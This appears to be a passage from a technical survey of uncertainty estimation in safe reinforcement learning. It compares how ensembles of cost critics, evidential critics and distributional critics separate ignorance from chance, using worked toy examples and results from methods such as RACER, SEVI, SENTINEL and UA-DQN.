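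R = 0.0145σ

So the financial formula only fixes a coefficient. For Passage A, the penalty is zero. For Passage B, σ is 5.4 and the method adds 0.15 × 0.0145 × 5.4, or about 0.012, to the cost side, which is tiny compared with the predicted cost of 3.8. A variant that applied the weight of 0.15 directly to σ, penalising disagreement 69 times as strongly, had lower costs on the navigation tasks.

The Lagrange multiplier λ also multiplies the penalty, so the penalty has no effect while the policy is within its limit on mean cost. In the main experiments, λ was positive in only 14.2% of the recorded updates, and in 0.1% of the updates for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

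These two facts make the main results hard to attribute to disagreement. Over 175 training runs on five tasks, none of six competing methods had both a higher mean return and a lower worst-case cost than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO's clearest win was on Push1, where a robot pushes a box. Its worst test episode there had an average cost per step of 0.198, against 0.282 for the next best method, and its return was also the highest. In shorter runs, however, BCPPO without the penalty had a slightly higher worst-case cost on Push1 (0.550 instead of 0.515) but a much better return, and it had a lower worst-case cost on Button1, a button-pressing task. With five runs per setting and large differences between runs, these comparisons don't establish that the penalty helps.

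The paper's tests of the signal itself are more informative, and they show that disagreement among critics responds to missing data, as it should. The experimenters retrained the critics of 15 trained policies without a chosen region of the data, such as the fifth of steps with the largest observations. They trained control ensembles on the same number of steps, drawn at random. The score was the probability that a step from the omitted region showed more disagreement than a step from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the region raised the score from 0.585 to 0.753, and from 0.571 to 0.670 for a region chosen in another way. Adding random noise to the control critics' targets did not produce the same effect.

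Disagreement among the critics did not indicate which predictions were wrong. Over 223,607 steps from test episodes, its correlation with the actual error in predicted cost was −0.03, and it picked out the worst tenth of errors with a score of 0.52, hardly better than chance. This may be partly because the critics shared a target. If the target is wrong, all the critics can be wrong together, even in a well-covered region. When the experimenters trained the critics on observed future costs instead, removing the region of large observations made disagreement a somewhat better guide to error.

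### Trusting the pessimistic members

Methods that filter single actions usually turn the ensemble into one cautious prediction.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* takes the maximum of four cost critics. Its agents adapt to new tasks by using the history of their interaction as an input, without any change to their weights. Before each action, the shield compares the highest predicted future cost, Q⁺, with b, the part of the episode's cost budget that the agent has not yet spent. It multiplies the action's weight by

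exp(−max(0, Q⁺ − b)).

An action within the budget keeps its full weight. For Passage B with b = 5, the factor is e⁻¹⁵, or about one in three million. The filter is therefore "soft" only for actions that slightly exceed the budget. In continuous tasks the shield applies the rule to eight actions sampled from the policy.

The maximum depends heavily on which critics are in the ensemble. If we drew four of our ten critics at random, the dissenting critic would be among them 40% of the time, and the shield would block Passage B. The other 60% of the time, all four would predict 2 and the shield would allow it. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a dissenting critic, but it is also more likely to include a faulty one that blocks a safe action.

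The shield also trains its critics on pessimistic targets, each of which uses the larger of two randomly drawn predictions for the next step. Disagreement about later states therefore raises the predicted cost of earlier actions. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, adding the shield to an agent reduced its mean cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised its return from 0.62 to 0.90. On the running task HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, by 39%. These results are for the whole shield, so they don't show how much using the larger prediction contributed.

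A separate diagnostic does compare the ensemble's maximum with its mean. It counts how often the prediction for an action is at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the lowest predicted cost from there on. Using the maximum instead of the mean raised this share from 78.6% to 89.8% in a car navigation task, but lowered it from 93.2% to 89.8% in a similar task with a simpler robot. Taking the maximum also raises the prediction for the next state, so it does not ensure that the current prediction is high enough.

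Averaging over several pessimistic critics reduces the influence of any one of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. Each of five critics predicts the probability that the robot will stay up over a fixed number of coming steps; 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. The critics learn from recorded falls instead of Bellman targets, so the method does not have to propagate uncertainty from state to state within this window. The filter applies CVaR across the critics with a share of 0.4, which means it averages the two most pessimistic predictions.

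The same rule applied to our ten critics averages the four highest predicted costs:

| How the ten predicted means are combined | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Mean plus the penalty from *BCPPO* | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| Mean of the four most pessimistic critics | 3.80 | 6.50 |
| Maximum | 3.80 | 20.00 |

The choice of rule determines whether B passes a limit of 5 but makes no difference to A. The CVaR here averages over the worst critics, whereas the CVaR in WCSAC averages over the worst outcomes.

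Critics that predict a probability of failure capture some of the danger of A. If a cost of 20 counts as a failure, each would predict a 10% risk. Their predictions would still not differ, and the designer would have to decide in advance which cost counts as failure.

Ju and colleagues use disagreement a second time, when the filter corrects an action. Let g be the gradient of predicted safety with respect to the action. The correction is

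g × shortfall / (‖g‖² + σ²/1000),

where the shortfall is the amount by which the action misses the safety condition. Here a larger disagreement σ makes the correction smaller, because the designers let the filter relax its condition when the critics are unsure. With σ = 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.1, the correction shrinks by only 1%. With a gradient of length 0.01, it shrinks by almost half. Disagreement therefore lowers the safety estimate, which makes the filter intervene more often, and also weakens its interventions where the action has little effect on predicted safety.

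On flat ground with random pushes, the critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. The critic classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 16.8% for SafeFall, but raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6%. These error rates are inconsistent with the reported accuracy of about 62% for both predictors, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute figures. SafeFall was also trained on differently constructed labels, and no reported experiment removes the critic's ensemble, so the ensemble's contribution is unknown.

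### Evidence from a single network

An ensemble multiplies the computation for each prediction. Dropout repeats the prediction several times with one network, switching off different random units each time, and uses the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. This avoids storing several networks but still requires repeated predictions. An evidential critic needs only one pass because the network outputs an uncertainty estimate directly.

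Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use such a critic to protect robots during training. Like SQRL's critic, it predicts a discounted probability of failure, and it learns this on the log-odds scale, which stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. The critic assumes that each training target comes from a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². Its output describes a distribution over possible bell curves, called the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, with four numbers:

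- m, the best estimate of the mean;
- n, the strength of the evidence for that estimate;
- κ and θ, the shape and scale of an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance.

Given the variance, μ itself follows a bell curve around m with variance σ²/n. The two kinds of uncertainty then have simple formulas:

aleatoric: E[σ²] = θ / (κ − 1)

epistemic: Var[μ] = θ / (n(κ − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by n, so n works like a number of observations. For a critic that predicts the cost of Passage A, the aleatoric variance should be 29.2. With n = 1,000, the epistemic variance is 0.029. Its square root is 0.17, the same as the disagreement among bootstrapped critics after 1,000 crossings. Unlike those critics, the evidential critic also outputs the aleatoric variance.

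The network also has to learn n. The training loss favors bell curves that make the observed targets likely, and adds a penalty of |z − m|(2n + κ), where z is the target. A large error therefore adds more to the loss when n is high, meaning that the network predicted strong evidence. For an action without data, n is itself an extrapolation, which is one source of later doubts about evidential estimates. In one region of failures, Shithil and Liu found that the epistemic estimate fell steadily as they increased the training data from 10% to 100% of 200 recorded trajectories.

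Their gate uses the epistemic estimate but not the aleatoric one. It replaces the proposed action with one from a recovery policy if

predicted risk ≥ τ_risk or epistemic variance ≥ τ_epi.

The recovery policy learned beforehand from people who steered the robot away from near-failures. Two critics run side by side, and the gate uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. For a real robot arm inserting a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for epistemic variance.

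The experiments compare this gate with one that uses the same critic but depends only on predicted risk. They count unsafe events throughout training and measure success for the final policy.

| Task | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk or uncertainty | Success, risk only | Success, risk or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block removal (simulated) | 234 | 154 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Nut transport (simulated) | 360 | 310 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
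| USB insertion (real robot) | 32 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

With the risk-only gate, the evidential critic was about as safe as an ordinary SQRL-style critic, which had 220, 358 and 35 unsafe events, so the improvement came from acting on uncertainty. This is stronger evidence for using an epistemic signal than the penalty experiments provide, although the real-robot figures come from only three training sessions per method.

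Speed is a weaker argument for the evidential critic. On the real robot, it took 2.6 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for an ensemble. The robot chose an action every 100 milliseconds, so even the ensemble was fast enough. The evidential critic's accuracy matters more. With distracting objects and rearranged cables, it correctly classified 74% of trajectories, averaged over safe and unsafe ones, compared with 64% for the ensemble and 58% for dropout.

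If a cost of 20 counts as a violation, a well-trained critic of this kind would assign Passage A a 10% risk and low epistemic variance, so the gate would let it through. Ideally, the critic would assign Passage B high epistemic variance, and the recovery policy would take over. A designer who cannot accept the risk from the guard can lower the risk threshold below 10% without changing how the gate treats unfamiliar actions. The maximum of an ensemble doesn't allow this adjustment because it merges risk and epistemic variance into one number.

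MUARL (2026) similarly separates predicted cost from model uncertainty by constraining each one. A low predicted cost therefore cannot offset high uncertainty, as it can when a method limits only their sum.

### Raising the prediction itself

An older approach does not measure uncertainty. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to overestimate the probability of failure for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contains. Their loss is the usual squared error plus a term that raises predictions for the policy's actions and lowers them for the recorded ones. The agent then uses this critic to filter its actions.

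If the critic can adjust each action's prediction independently, the result has a simple form:

prediction = target + w (p / q − 1)

Here p is the share of the policy's choices that go to the action, q is the action's share of the data, and w is the weight of the extra term. The same formula can be applied to cost. Suppose w is 0.1 and the agent has now crossed Passage A 99 times and Passage B once, at a cost of 2. If the policy chooses each passage half the time, the critic predicts a cost of 3.75 for A and 6.9 for B. The limit of 5 therefore excludes B, although its only recorded cost was below the limit. If B made up a tenth of the data, its predicted cost would be 2.4 and the agent could cross it.

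The amount that the extra term adds to the prediction shrinks with more data, as a measure of ignorance should, but the agent receives only the total. The critic would make the same prediction for B as for a well-known passage that has a cost of 6.9 every day and that the policy chooses as often as it appears in the data. To recover the added amount, the designer would have to train a second critic without the extra term and subtract its prediction from the first critic's.

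## Ensembles of distributional cost critics

In an ensemble of distributional critics trained on the same task, each critic predicts a full distribution of the cost return. The spread within each prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. The ten critics for Passages A and B form such an ensemble.

### Splitting the variance

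Suppose critic i predicts a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let m be the average of the ten means. To draw a cost z from the pooled distribution, we pick a critic at random and then draw from its prediction. The distance of z from m has two pieces:

z − m = (z − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − m)

Now square both sides and average over many draws. The cross term, 2(z − μᵢ)(μᵢ − m), averages to zero because each critic's draws centre on its own mean. The squares that remain give the law of total variance:

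pooled variance = average of vᵢ + variance of μᵢ

The first term estimates chance and the second estimates ignorance. For Passage A, every critic has a mean of 3.8 and a variance of 29.16, so all of the pooled variance of 29.16 lies within the critics. For Passage B, every critic has a variance of zero, but nine have a mean of 2 and one has a mean of 20. The variance of these means is also 29.16, so all of the pooled variance lies between the critics.

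The second term, the variance between critics, is the squared error that the agent should expect if the votes are sound probabilities. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the squared distance between a critic's prediction and the true mean. The ensemble predicts 3.8 for Passage B. If the true cost is 2, the squared error is 3.24, and if it is 20, the squared error is 262.44. Averaging these with nine votes for the first and one for the second gives 29.16, which equals the variance between critics.

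*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the law of total variance to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a list of ensemble members. It also gives a second split based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Entropy is zero for an outcome that is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss.

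pooled entropy = average entropy of the critics + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the agent would learn, on average, about which critic is right by observing one cost. The pooled entropy is 0.47 bits for both passages. On Passage A, each critic's own entropy is also 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is zero and another crossing would not help the agent choose between critics. On Passage B, each critic's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits and one crossing would show which critics are right.

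Entropy does not depend on the size of the costs. If the bad crossing of Passage B cost 2,000 instead of 20, the mutual information would still be 0.47 bits. Mutual information therefore better indicates how much the agent could learn than how much harm it risks.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by letting a learner choose which data to collect next. In a small simulated world with irregular noise, the learner reached a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18 when it chose by mutual information and 0.57 when it chose by total entropy. On a task where the noise had two separate peaks, the scores were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because both measures favoured the same data. The split also depended on how they approximated the distribution over weights. Their preferred setting agreed with a slow reference method, but two others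 did not. The algebra holds for any set of predictions, so it cannot show whether the ensemble members disagree because they lack data or for some other reason.

### Critics with the same mean

The two splits can contradict each other. In a third example, Passage C, five critics predict a cost of 3.8 every day and the other five predict the same distribution as for Passage A. All ten means are 3.8, so the variance between them is zero. The law of total variance therefore attributes all of the pooled variance, 14.58, to chance, although half of the critics leave out the guard. The mutual information, however, is one bit, since a single crossing would show which half is right.

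*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information has an advantage over the simpler variance split because it responds to the shape of each prediction. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures roughly agree when every ensemble member predicts something close to a bell curve with a similar variance, and diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails. Costs from rare accidents belong to the second group, so the variance split is least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety.

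Comparing the critics at each quantile avoids much of this problem and keeps the units of cost. Let qᵢ(τ) be the cost that critic i predicts for quantile τ. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the pooled variance also splits as follows:

ignorance: the variance of qᵢ(τ) across critics, averaged over τ

chance: the variance across τ of the critics' average quantile

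This gives the same answers as before for Passages A and B. For Passage C, the critics predict 3.8 or 2 at quantiles below 0.9, with a variance of 0.81, and 3.8 or 20 above 0.9, with a variance of 65.61. The weighted average is 7.29, so half of the pooled variance now counts as ignorance. This estimate can never be smaller than the variance between the means, because it counts the differences between critics at every quantile, including those that cancel when each critic's predictions are averaged.

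A designer can also compare only the quantiles that matter for safety. Li and colleagues use only those that determine CVaR to guide exploration. For Passage C, the critics' predicted means are identical, but their predictions for the worst 5% of outcomes have a standard deviation of 8.1.

Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, used the per-quantile variance in a method called UA-DDPG, which trains several actors and several quantile critics. The method uses aleatoric uncertainty only to evaluate actions. The actors maximise a CVaR computed from the critics' average quantiles, which makes them averse to aleatoric risk. The method uses epistemic uncertainty, measured by the critics' disagreement, only for exploration. During training, the agent sometimes starts from the actor's choice, moves in the direction in which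 disagreement rises fastest, and takes the action on that line where disagreement is highest.

On a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary method with one critic had an average return of 1,111 over 20 runs. UA-DDPG with three critics had 1,675 when it maximised the mean and 1,742 when it maximised the worst third of outcomes. Two critics did worse than three in a comparable setting (1,382 against 1,632). But in a search task inside a cube, ten critics did worse than either two or three, and Kanazawa and colleagues could not explain why. In a simulated power grid, UA-DDPG learned faster than the ordinary method at first, but its return was lower by step 15,000. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that exploring by disagreement between critics may be harder in a strongly random environment. None of these experiments had a separate cost or counted accidents, so they support separating the two kinds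 of uncertainty as an aid to learning but don't show whether it improves safety.

### One number for the policy

A policy that compares predicted harm with a limit needs a single number. The rules for producing that number treat Passages A and B very differently.

| Rule | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of the pooled distribution | 20 | 20 |
| Worst half of the pooled distribution | 5.6 | 5.6 |
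| Worst 5% of each critic's outcomes, averaged over all critics | 20 | 3.8 |
| Worst 5% of each critic's outcomes, averaged over the worst half of critics | 20 | 5.6 |
| Mean of each critic's outcomes, for the worst tenth of critics | 3.8 | 20 |
| Worst 5% of the average quantiles, plus the disagreement there (β = 1) | 20 | 9.2 |

The first two rules apply one risk measure to the pool and cannot separate the passages. The next three apply one measure to outcomes and then another to critics, so a designer can set aversion to aleatoric and epistemic risk separately. The last rule adds the critics' disagreement at each quantile, and its β is also a separate setting for epistemic risk, since it does not affect Passage A.

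### RACER and the pooled tail

RACER, which Stachowicz and Levine built for a small off-road car, trains its policy to maximise the CVaR of the distribution pooled across its critics. Each critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of bins and computes its Bellman targets from its own predictions. Disagreement between critics about later states therefore propagates back to earlier actions, which does not happen in *BCPPO*.

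RACER does not keep cost apart from reward. Its critics predict a return that rises with speed, and a rollover ends the episode with no reward, so danger appears as a tail of low returns. The two theorems in the paper concern returns. For costs, where the bad tail lies at the top, the first one becomes

CVaR_α(pooled) ≥ average of CVaR_α(Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the cost return that critic i predicts. The threshold definition of CVaR from the discussion of the closed road explains why. Averaging the critics' own CVaRs allows each critic to use the threshold ν that suits it best, while the pool must use one ν for all of them, and this can only raise the result. For the worst 5% of Passage B, nine critics use ν = 2 and the tenth uses ν = 20, for an average of 3.8. A common threshold of 2 gives 2 + 1.8/0.05 = 38, and a common threshold of 20 gives 20, which is the lowest possible value. (The published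 proof swaps the pooled distribution for a weighted sum of the critics' costs, which is a different quantity, but the theorem itself is correct.)

Stachowicz and Levine call the difference between the two sides the ensemble CVaR gap. It is zero for Passage A and 16.2 for Passage B, so pooling penalizes epistemic uncertainty without an explicit term for it.

The second theorem says how large this penalty can be. If a distribution's tail is its worst share α, the penalty is at most the earth mover's distance between the pooled tail and each critic's tail, averaged over the critics. The earth mover's distance is the average distance that probability must travel to turn one tail into the other. For Passage B, the pooled tail lies entirely at 20. Nine critics have their tails at 2, a distance of 18, and the tenth has its tail at 20, a distance of zero. The average is 16.2, which equals the penalty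 in this case.

The gap can also be zero when the critics disagree. The paper constructs such a case, which can be adapted to costs. Suppose half of the critics predict a cost of 2 or 8 with equal probability, and the other half predict 2 or 20 with equal probability. For the worst half of outcomes, the critics' CVaRs are 8 and 20, with an average of 14. The worst half of the pool contains 8 and 20 in equal shares, so its CVaR is also 14. The gap is zero because the critics disagree only on how bad the crossing is when it goes wrong, so the same threshold separates the worst half of outcomes for all of them. In randomly generated mixtures of bell curves, however, Stachowicz and Levine found that the gap closely followed the distance between the tails.

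### One warning among many critics

A larger α gives less weight to a high cost predicted by only one critic. For Passage B, the dissenting critic contributes a tenth of the pooled probability. Its predictions fill the worst 5% and the worst 10%, so both average 20. They fill half of the worst 20%, which averages 11, and a fifth of the worst 50%, which averages 5.6. Adding critics has a similar effect if only one dissents. With 40 critics, the dissenting critic's predictions fill half of the worst 5%, and the CVaR falls from 20 to 11.

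The paper shows a warning of this kind from a simulated drive that ended in a rollover. Shortly before the car tipped over, only one critic in the ensemble assigned a noticeable probability to failure. The pooled mean hardly changed, but the mean of the worst 10% fell sharply.

In the driving tests, a policy trained on the worst 10% of outcomes (α = 0.1) was faster than one trained on the mean and failed much less often. Performance dropped steeply when α was 0.05 or less. A very small α would let almost any pessimistic critic control the policy, but it also makes the policy more averse to aleatoric risk, so this test can't show which of the two effects slowed the car.

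### Writing ignorance into the spread

An ensemble provides no warning if all its members extrapolate in the same way. If all ten critics wrongly predicted a cost of 2 for Passage B, the pooled CVaR would be 2. RACER therefore adds a second source of pessimism, a term in the training loss that raises the entropy of the predictions for actions outside the range the car may currently use and lowers it for actions inside. Outside the range, each critic learns to spread its probability over many possible outcomes even though it has seen none of them.

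If all ten critics spread their predictions for Passage B evenly between 0 and 20, the worst 5% would average 19.5, and the policy would avoid the passage even though the critics agreed. Under the law of total variance, the entire variance, about 33, would then fall within the critics and be mislabelled as chance. This does not affect RACER, which uses only the pooled predictions, but a method that needed to know whether another crossing would help would get the wrong answer.

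Inside the permitted range, the entropy term can also make the critic understate real randomness. The printed loss gives the entropy term the same weight as the term that fits the data. For a critic that can assign probability only to costs of 2 and 20, the combined loss on Passage A is lowest when the predicted probability of the guard is about 2%, although the guard is present on 10% of days. The predicted cost of the worst 5% of days would then average about 9.6 instead of 20. A smaller weight would reduce this distortion, and in a large network other training examples would also influence the prediction.

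### Widening the action limits

RACER starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics learn. If the policy requests a speed a and the current limits are v⁻ and v⁺, the car receives

η tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ,

where μ is the midpoint between the limits and η is half the distance between them. With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a request for 1.5 becomes 1.46, while a request for 3 becomes 1.96. If the upper limit rises to 4, the same request for 3 becomes 2.92. Requests well inside the limits hardly change, so the policy does not have to relearn its behaviour each time a limit moves.

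The pooled CVaR also controls the limit, v⁺. Each training step moves v⁺ in the direction that improves the predicted worst outcomes. While the critics disagree about speeds just above the limit, the worst outcomes predicted there are bad, so the limit stays where it is. Once the car has gathered enough data near the limit, the critics disagree less and the limit can rise.

This lets the agent gain experience that a fixed filter would prevent. It works because danger increases gradually with speed and slow driving is almost always safe. Stachowicz and Levine list the need for such a safe region as a limitation of the method. Passage B has no equivalent of slow driving, because the agent either crosses it or does not.

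### RACER's results

The main tests used a simulated off-road vehicle on flat and on bumpy ground. The table gives the number of rollovers during 250,000 training steps and the average speed of the final policy in metres per second, each averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
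| Safety critic as an action filter | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC with a Gaussian critic | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had the fewest rollovers on both surfaces and was no slower than the earlier methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the action filter from SQRL, which had to learn during the task, without its usual practice environment.

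Removing the epistemic part of RACER increased rollovers from 69 ± 4 to 122 ± 17 on flat ground and from 100 ± 9 to 165 ± 29 on bumpy ground (± standard deviation between seeds), so the difference is unlikely to be luck. On a running robot that had to stay upright, failures rose from 11 to 23, but the seeds varied too much for a firm conclusion. Even without the epistemic part, RACER had fewer than half as many rollovers as soft actor-critic, so CVaR and the speed limits must account for much of the improvement.

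The variant without the epistemic part lacks both the ensemble and the entropy term, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. It also provides little evidence about the value of separating epistemic from aleatoric risk, because RACER adds the two and gives the policy only the total. *BCPPO* describes this as exposing the policy to both jointly. Testing separation would require keeping the same critics and comparing the pooled CVaR with a rule that has a separate parameter for disagreement among them.

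The real car, one tenth of full size, drove a figure-eight course outdoors. During training, soft actor-critic had four failures, two of them above 2 metres per second. RACER had two, both at lower speeds, and its final lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for soft actor-critic. The paper's introduction says that failures fell by more than half, but its table shows a fall of exactly half. The test shows that the method works on real hardware, but it gives little idea of how much safer the method is, because there were only six failures in total and the paper gives no figures for variation between runs.

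### One risk measure for outcomes, another for critics

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) had already proposed the two-stage alternative, called composite risk, in *SENTINEL*. The agent first applies a risk measure to each critic's predicted outcomes, which gives one number per critic, and then applies a second risk measure to those numbers. If both measures are CVaR, the designer can set separate α levels for aleatoric and epistemic risk.

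They prove that the combination is coherent if both measures are, so it avoids the inconsistency of SDAC's formula.

Eriksson and colleagues also prove that an additive combination of the two risks is a special case, in which the second measure is a plain average over critics. This is the third rule in the table above, and it gives 3.8 for Passage B however cautious the first measure is. They conclude that additive methods underestimate the effect of ignorance.

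That conclusion depends on an unusual definition. The paper's "aleatory risk" is the difference between the average of the critics' CVaRs and the CVaR of the pool. Apart from its sign, this is RACER's ensemble CVaR gap. It is zero for Passage A, where all of the risk comes from chance, and has a magnitude of 16.2 for Passage B, where none of it does. Other sums do respond to ignorance, such as a bound that adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted cost, which rises whenever the critics diverge.

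The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Eriksson and colleagues trained three versions of a four-critic ensemble on a simulated highway with ten other vehicles, with 20 runs each. The version that maximised mean return had 617 crashes, and the one that averaged the critics' CVaRs, which accounts only for chance, had 646. The composite version, which adds a second risk measure to account for ignorance, had 341. The learner was otherwise the same, so the drop from 646 comes from the second risk measure. The composite version also had the highest return, partly because the reward already penalises unsafe driving. UA-DQN, which adds the variances for chance and ignorance, had 1,061 crashes, but it uses a different learner.

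With four equally weighted critics, the worst 25% is the single most pessimistic critic, so composite CVaR at that level is the maximum of the critics' tail risks. One faulty critic can therefore block a safe action.

SENTINEL, which trains each critic on its own random third of the data, counters this by giving less weight to a critic whose prediction is far from the pooled one. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the text describes the weights this way.) On the balancing task CartPole, moderate weighting led to fewer falls than very weak or very strong weighting. For a safety critic, however, the outlier may be the only one that is right. Suppose each of the ten critics for Passage B assigns 1% probability to the cost it considers unlikely. With the weighting strength that worked best on CartPole, the dissenting critic's weight would fall from 10% to about 0.3%, so its warning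 would barely affect the pooled prediction.

### Later ensembles

*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates both kinds of uncertainty and then merges them. It trains a driving policy on the average of the critics' CVaRs. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of those CVaRs, and aleatoric uncertainty as the average of the critics' own standard deviations. With CVaR taken over the worst 5% of outcomes, Passage A has an epistemic uncertainty of 0 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 5.4, and Passage B has the reverse, so the two measures separate the passages perfectly.

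The method then combines the two numbers into one "joint uncertainty", with more weight on whichever is unusually high compared with recent steps. If both have had the same recent history, Passages A and B receive the same joint uncertainty. This number determines how strictly a safety filter restricts the car. Yu and colleagues report that the method was safer than their baselines at simulated intersections, without a loss of traffic efficiency. A stricter filter is a reasonable response to either kind of uncertainty while the car is in traffic, but engineers can't tell from the joint uncertainty whether to collect more data. A year later, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* also uses separate estimates jointly to adjust the slack in a safety constraint.

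Yu and colleagues use fixed random networks, as well as different starting weights, to make their critics disagree where data is missing. Each critic's output is a weighted average of the outputs of a trained network and a second network whose random weights never change. Where data exists, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so the critics agree. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to compensate, so the fixed networks keep the critics' predictions apart. But all the critics learn from a shared target, the ensemble's average prediction for the next state, which has the same drawback as in *BCPPO*.

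Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes projection ensembles, which combine critics that represent distributions differently. A distributional critic cannot store every distribution, so it must project the target onto a simpler form after each Bellman update. A categorical critic learns the probabilities of a fixed set of costs, while a quantile critic learns the costs at fixed probabilities. These forms lead networks to generalise differently, even from the same data. Small mixed ensembles explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles of critics of one type.

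The tests concerned exploration for reward. A safety critic that combined categorical and quantile critics would have to allow for disagreement caused by how they represent costs. Suppose a categorical critic has bins at 0 and 5 but none at 2. If the cost is always 2, the usual projection represents it as 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, which has the right mean but a variance of 6. A quantile critic can represent the same cost exactly. The two would therefore disagree about the spread of costs in even the most familiar passage, and more data would not remove the disagreement. Using finer bins reduces it, as does comparing only the critics' means, though a comparison of means would miss the guard in Passage C.

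## How the two kinds of uncertainty become confounded

An ensemble of distributional critics estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the spread within each critic's predicted distribution, and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between critics. In practice, each kind of uncertainty can affect the estimate of the other, and the direction of the error depends on its cause.

### A critic with too little training

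A distributional critic predicts a spread before it has learned anything, because its random starting weights already produce quantiles. Until data corrects them, this spread looks like aleatoric uncertainty. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that if critics disagree about the shape of a distribution, the variance of a single critic's quantiles overestimates aleatoric uncertainty on average.

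The paper's correction uses two networks trained separately on the same data. If q₁(τ) and q₂(τ) are their predictions for quantile τ, the estimates are:

ignorance: half the average of (q₁(τ) − q₂(τ))²

chance: the covariance of q₁(τ) and q₂(τ) across τ

The covariance counts only the variation that both networks predict. Suppose Passage B really costs 2 every day, but the first network wrongly predicts the same guard as in Passage A, while the second predicts 2 at every quantile. Using the first network alone, we would attribute a variance of 29.16 to chance. With both networks, the covariance is zero and the estimate of ignorance is 16.2, so the correction rightly treats the imaginary guard as ignorance. The correction can't detect a false spread that both networks share. If both had predicted the guard, the covariance would be 29.16 and the estimate of ignorance would be zero.

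Two networks are also a small sample. If we draw two predictions independently from the ten critics' predictions for Passage B, the estimated ignorance is zero 82% of the time, because the predictions match, and 162 the other 18%. These estimates average to the correct value, 29.16, but no single pair gives an estimate close to it. The paper proves that more quantiles make the estimate steadier if a network's errors at different quantiles are uncorrelated. On Passage B, each critic's error is the same at every quantile, so more quantiles do not help. In the paper's check, a network with ten neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks.

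The paper's method, UA-DQN, subtracts a multiple of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty from an action's value and uses the estimated epistemic uncertainty to explore. Its safety test is a small grid world with a cliff. The short route has an expected return of 4.8 but runs along a ledge, where wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%. The safe route always returns 4. Two risk-averse versions of the agent, which differed only in how they estimated aleatoric uncertainty, both learned to take the safe route. Over 30 runs, however, the version that used one network's variance took longer to learn this and fell more often than the version that used the covariance. Overestimating aleatoric uncertainty therefore led to more falls, presumably because it also lowered the estimated value of the safe route.

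*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* adapts UA-DQN for a proof-of-concept agent that advises on critical care, on the grounds that even distributional methods do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Noise that looks like unfamiliarity

Noise in the costs also makes critics disagree. After n crossings of Passage A, bootstrapped critics disagree by about 5.4/√n, which correctly measures ignorance about the mean cost. This disagreement is misleading when a designer uses it to decide which actions are unfamiliar.

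If an agent treats an action as unfamiliar while the disagreement is above 0.5, passage A stays unfamiliar for the first 116 crossings. A quieter passage, with a tenth of the spread, becomes familiar after two. With one fixed threshold, the agent therefore needs far more experience in noisy places than in quiet ones.

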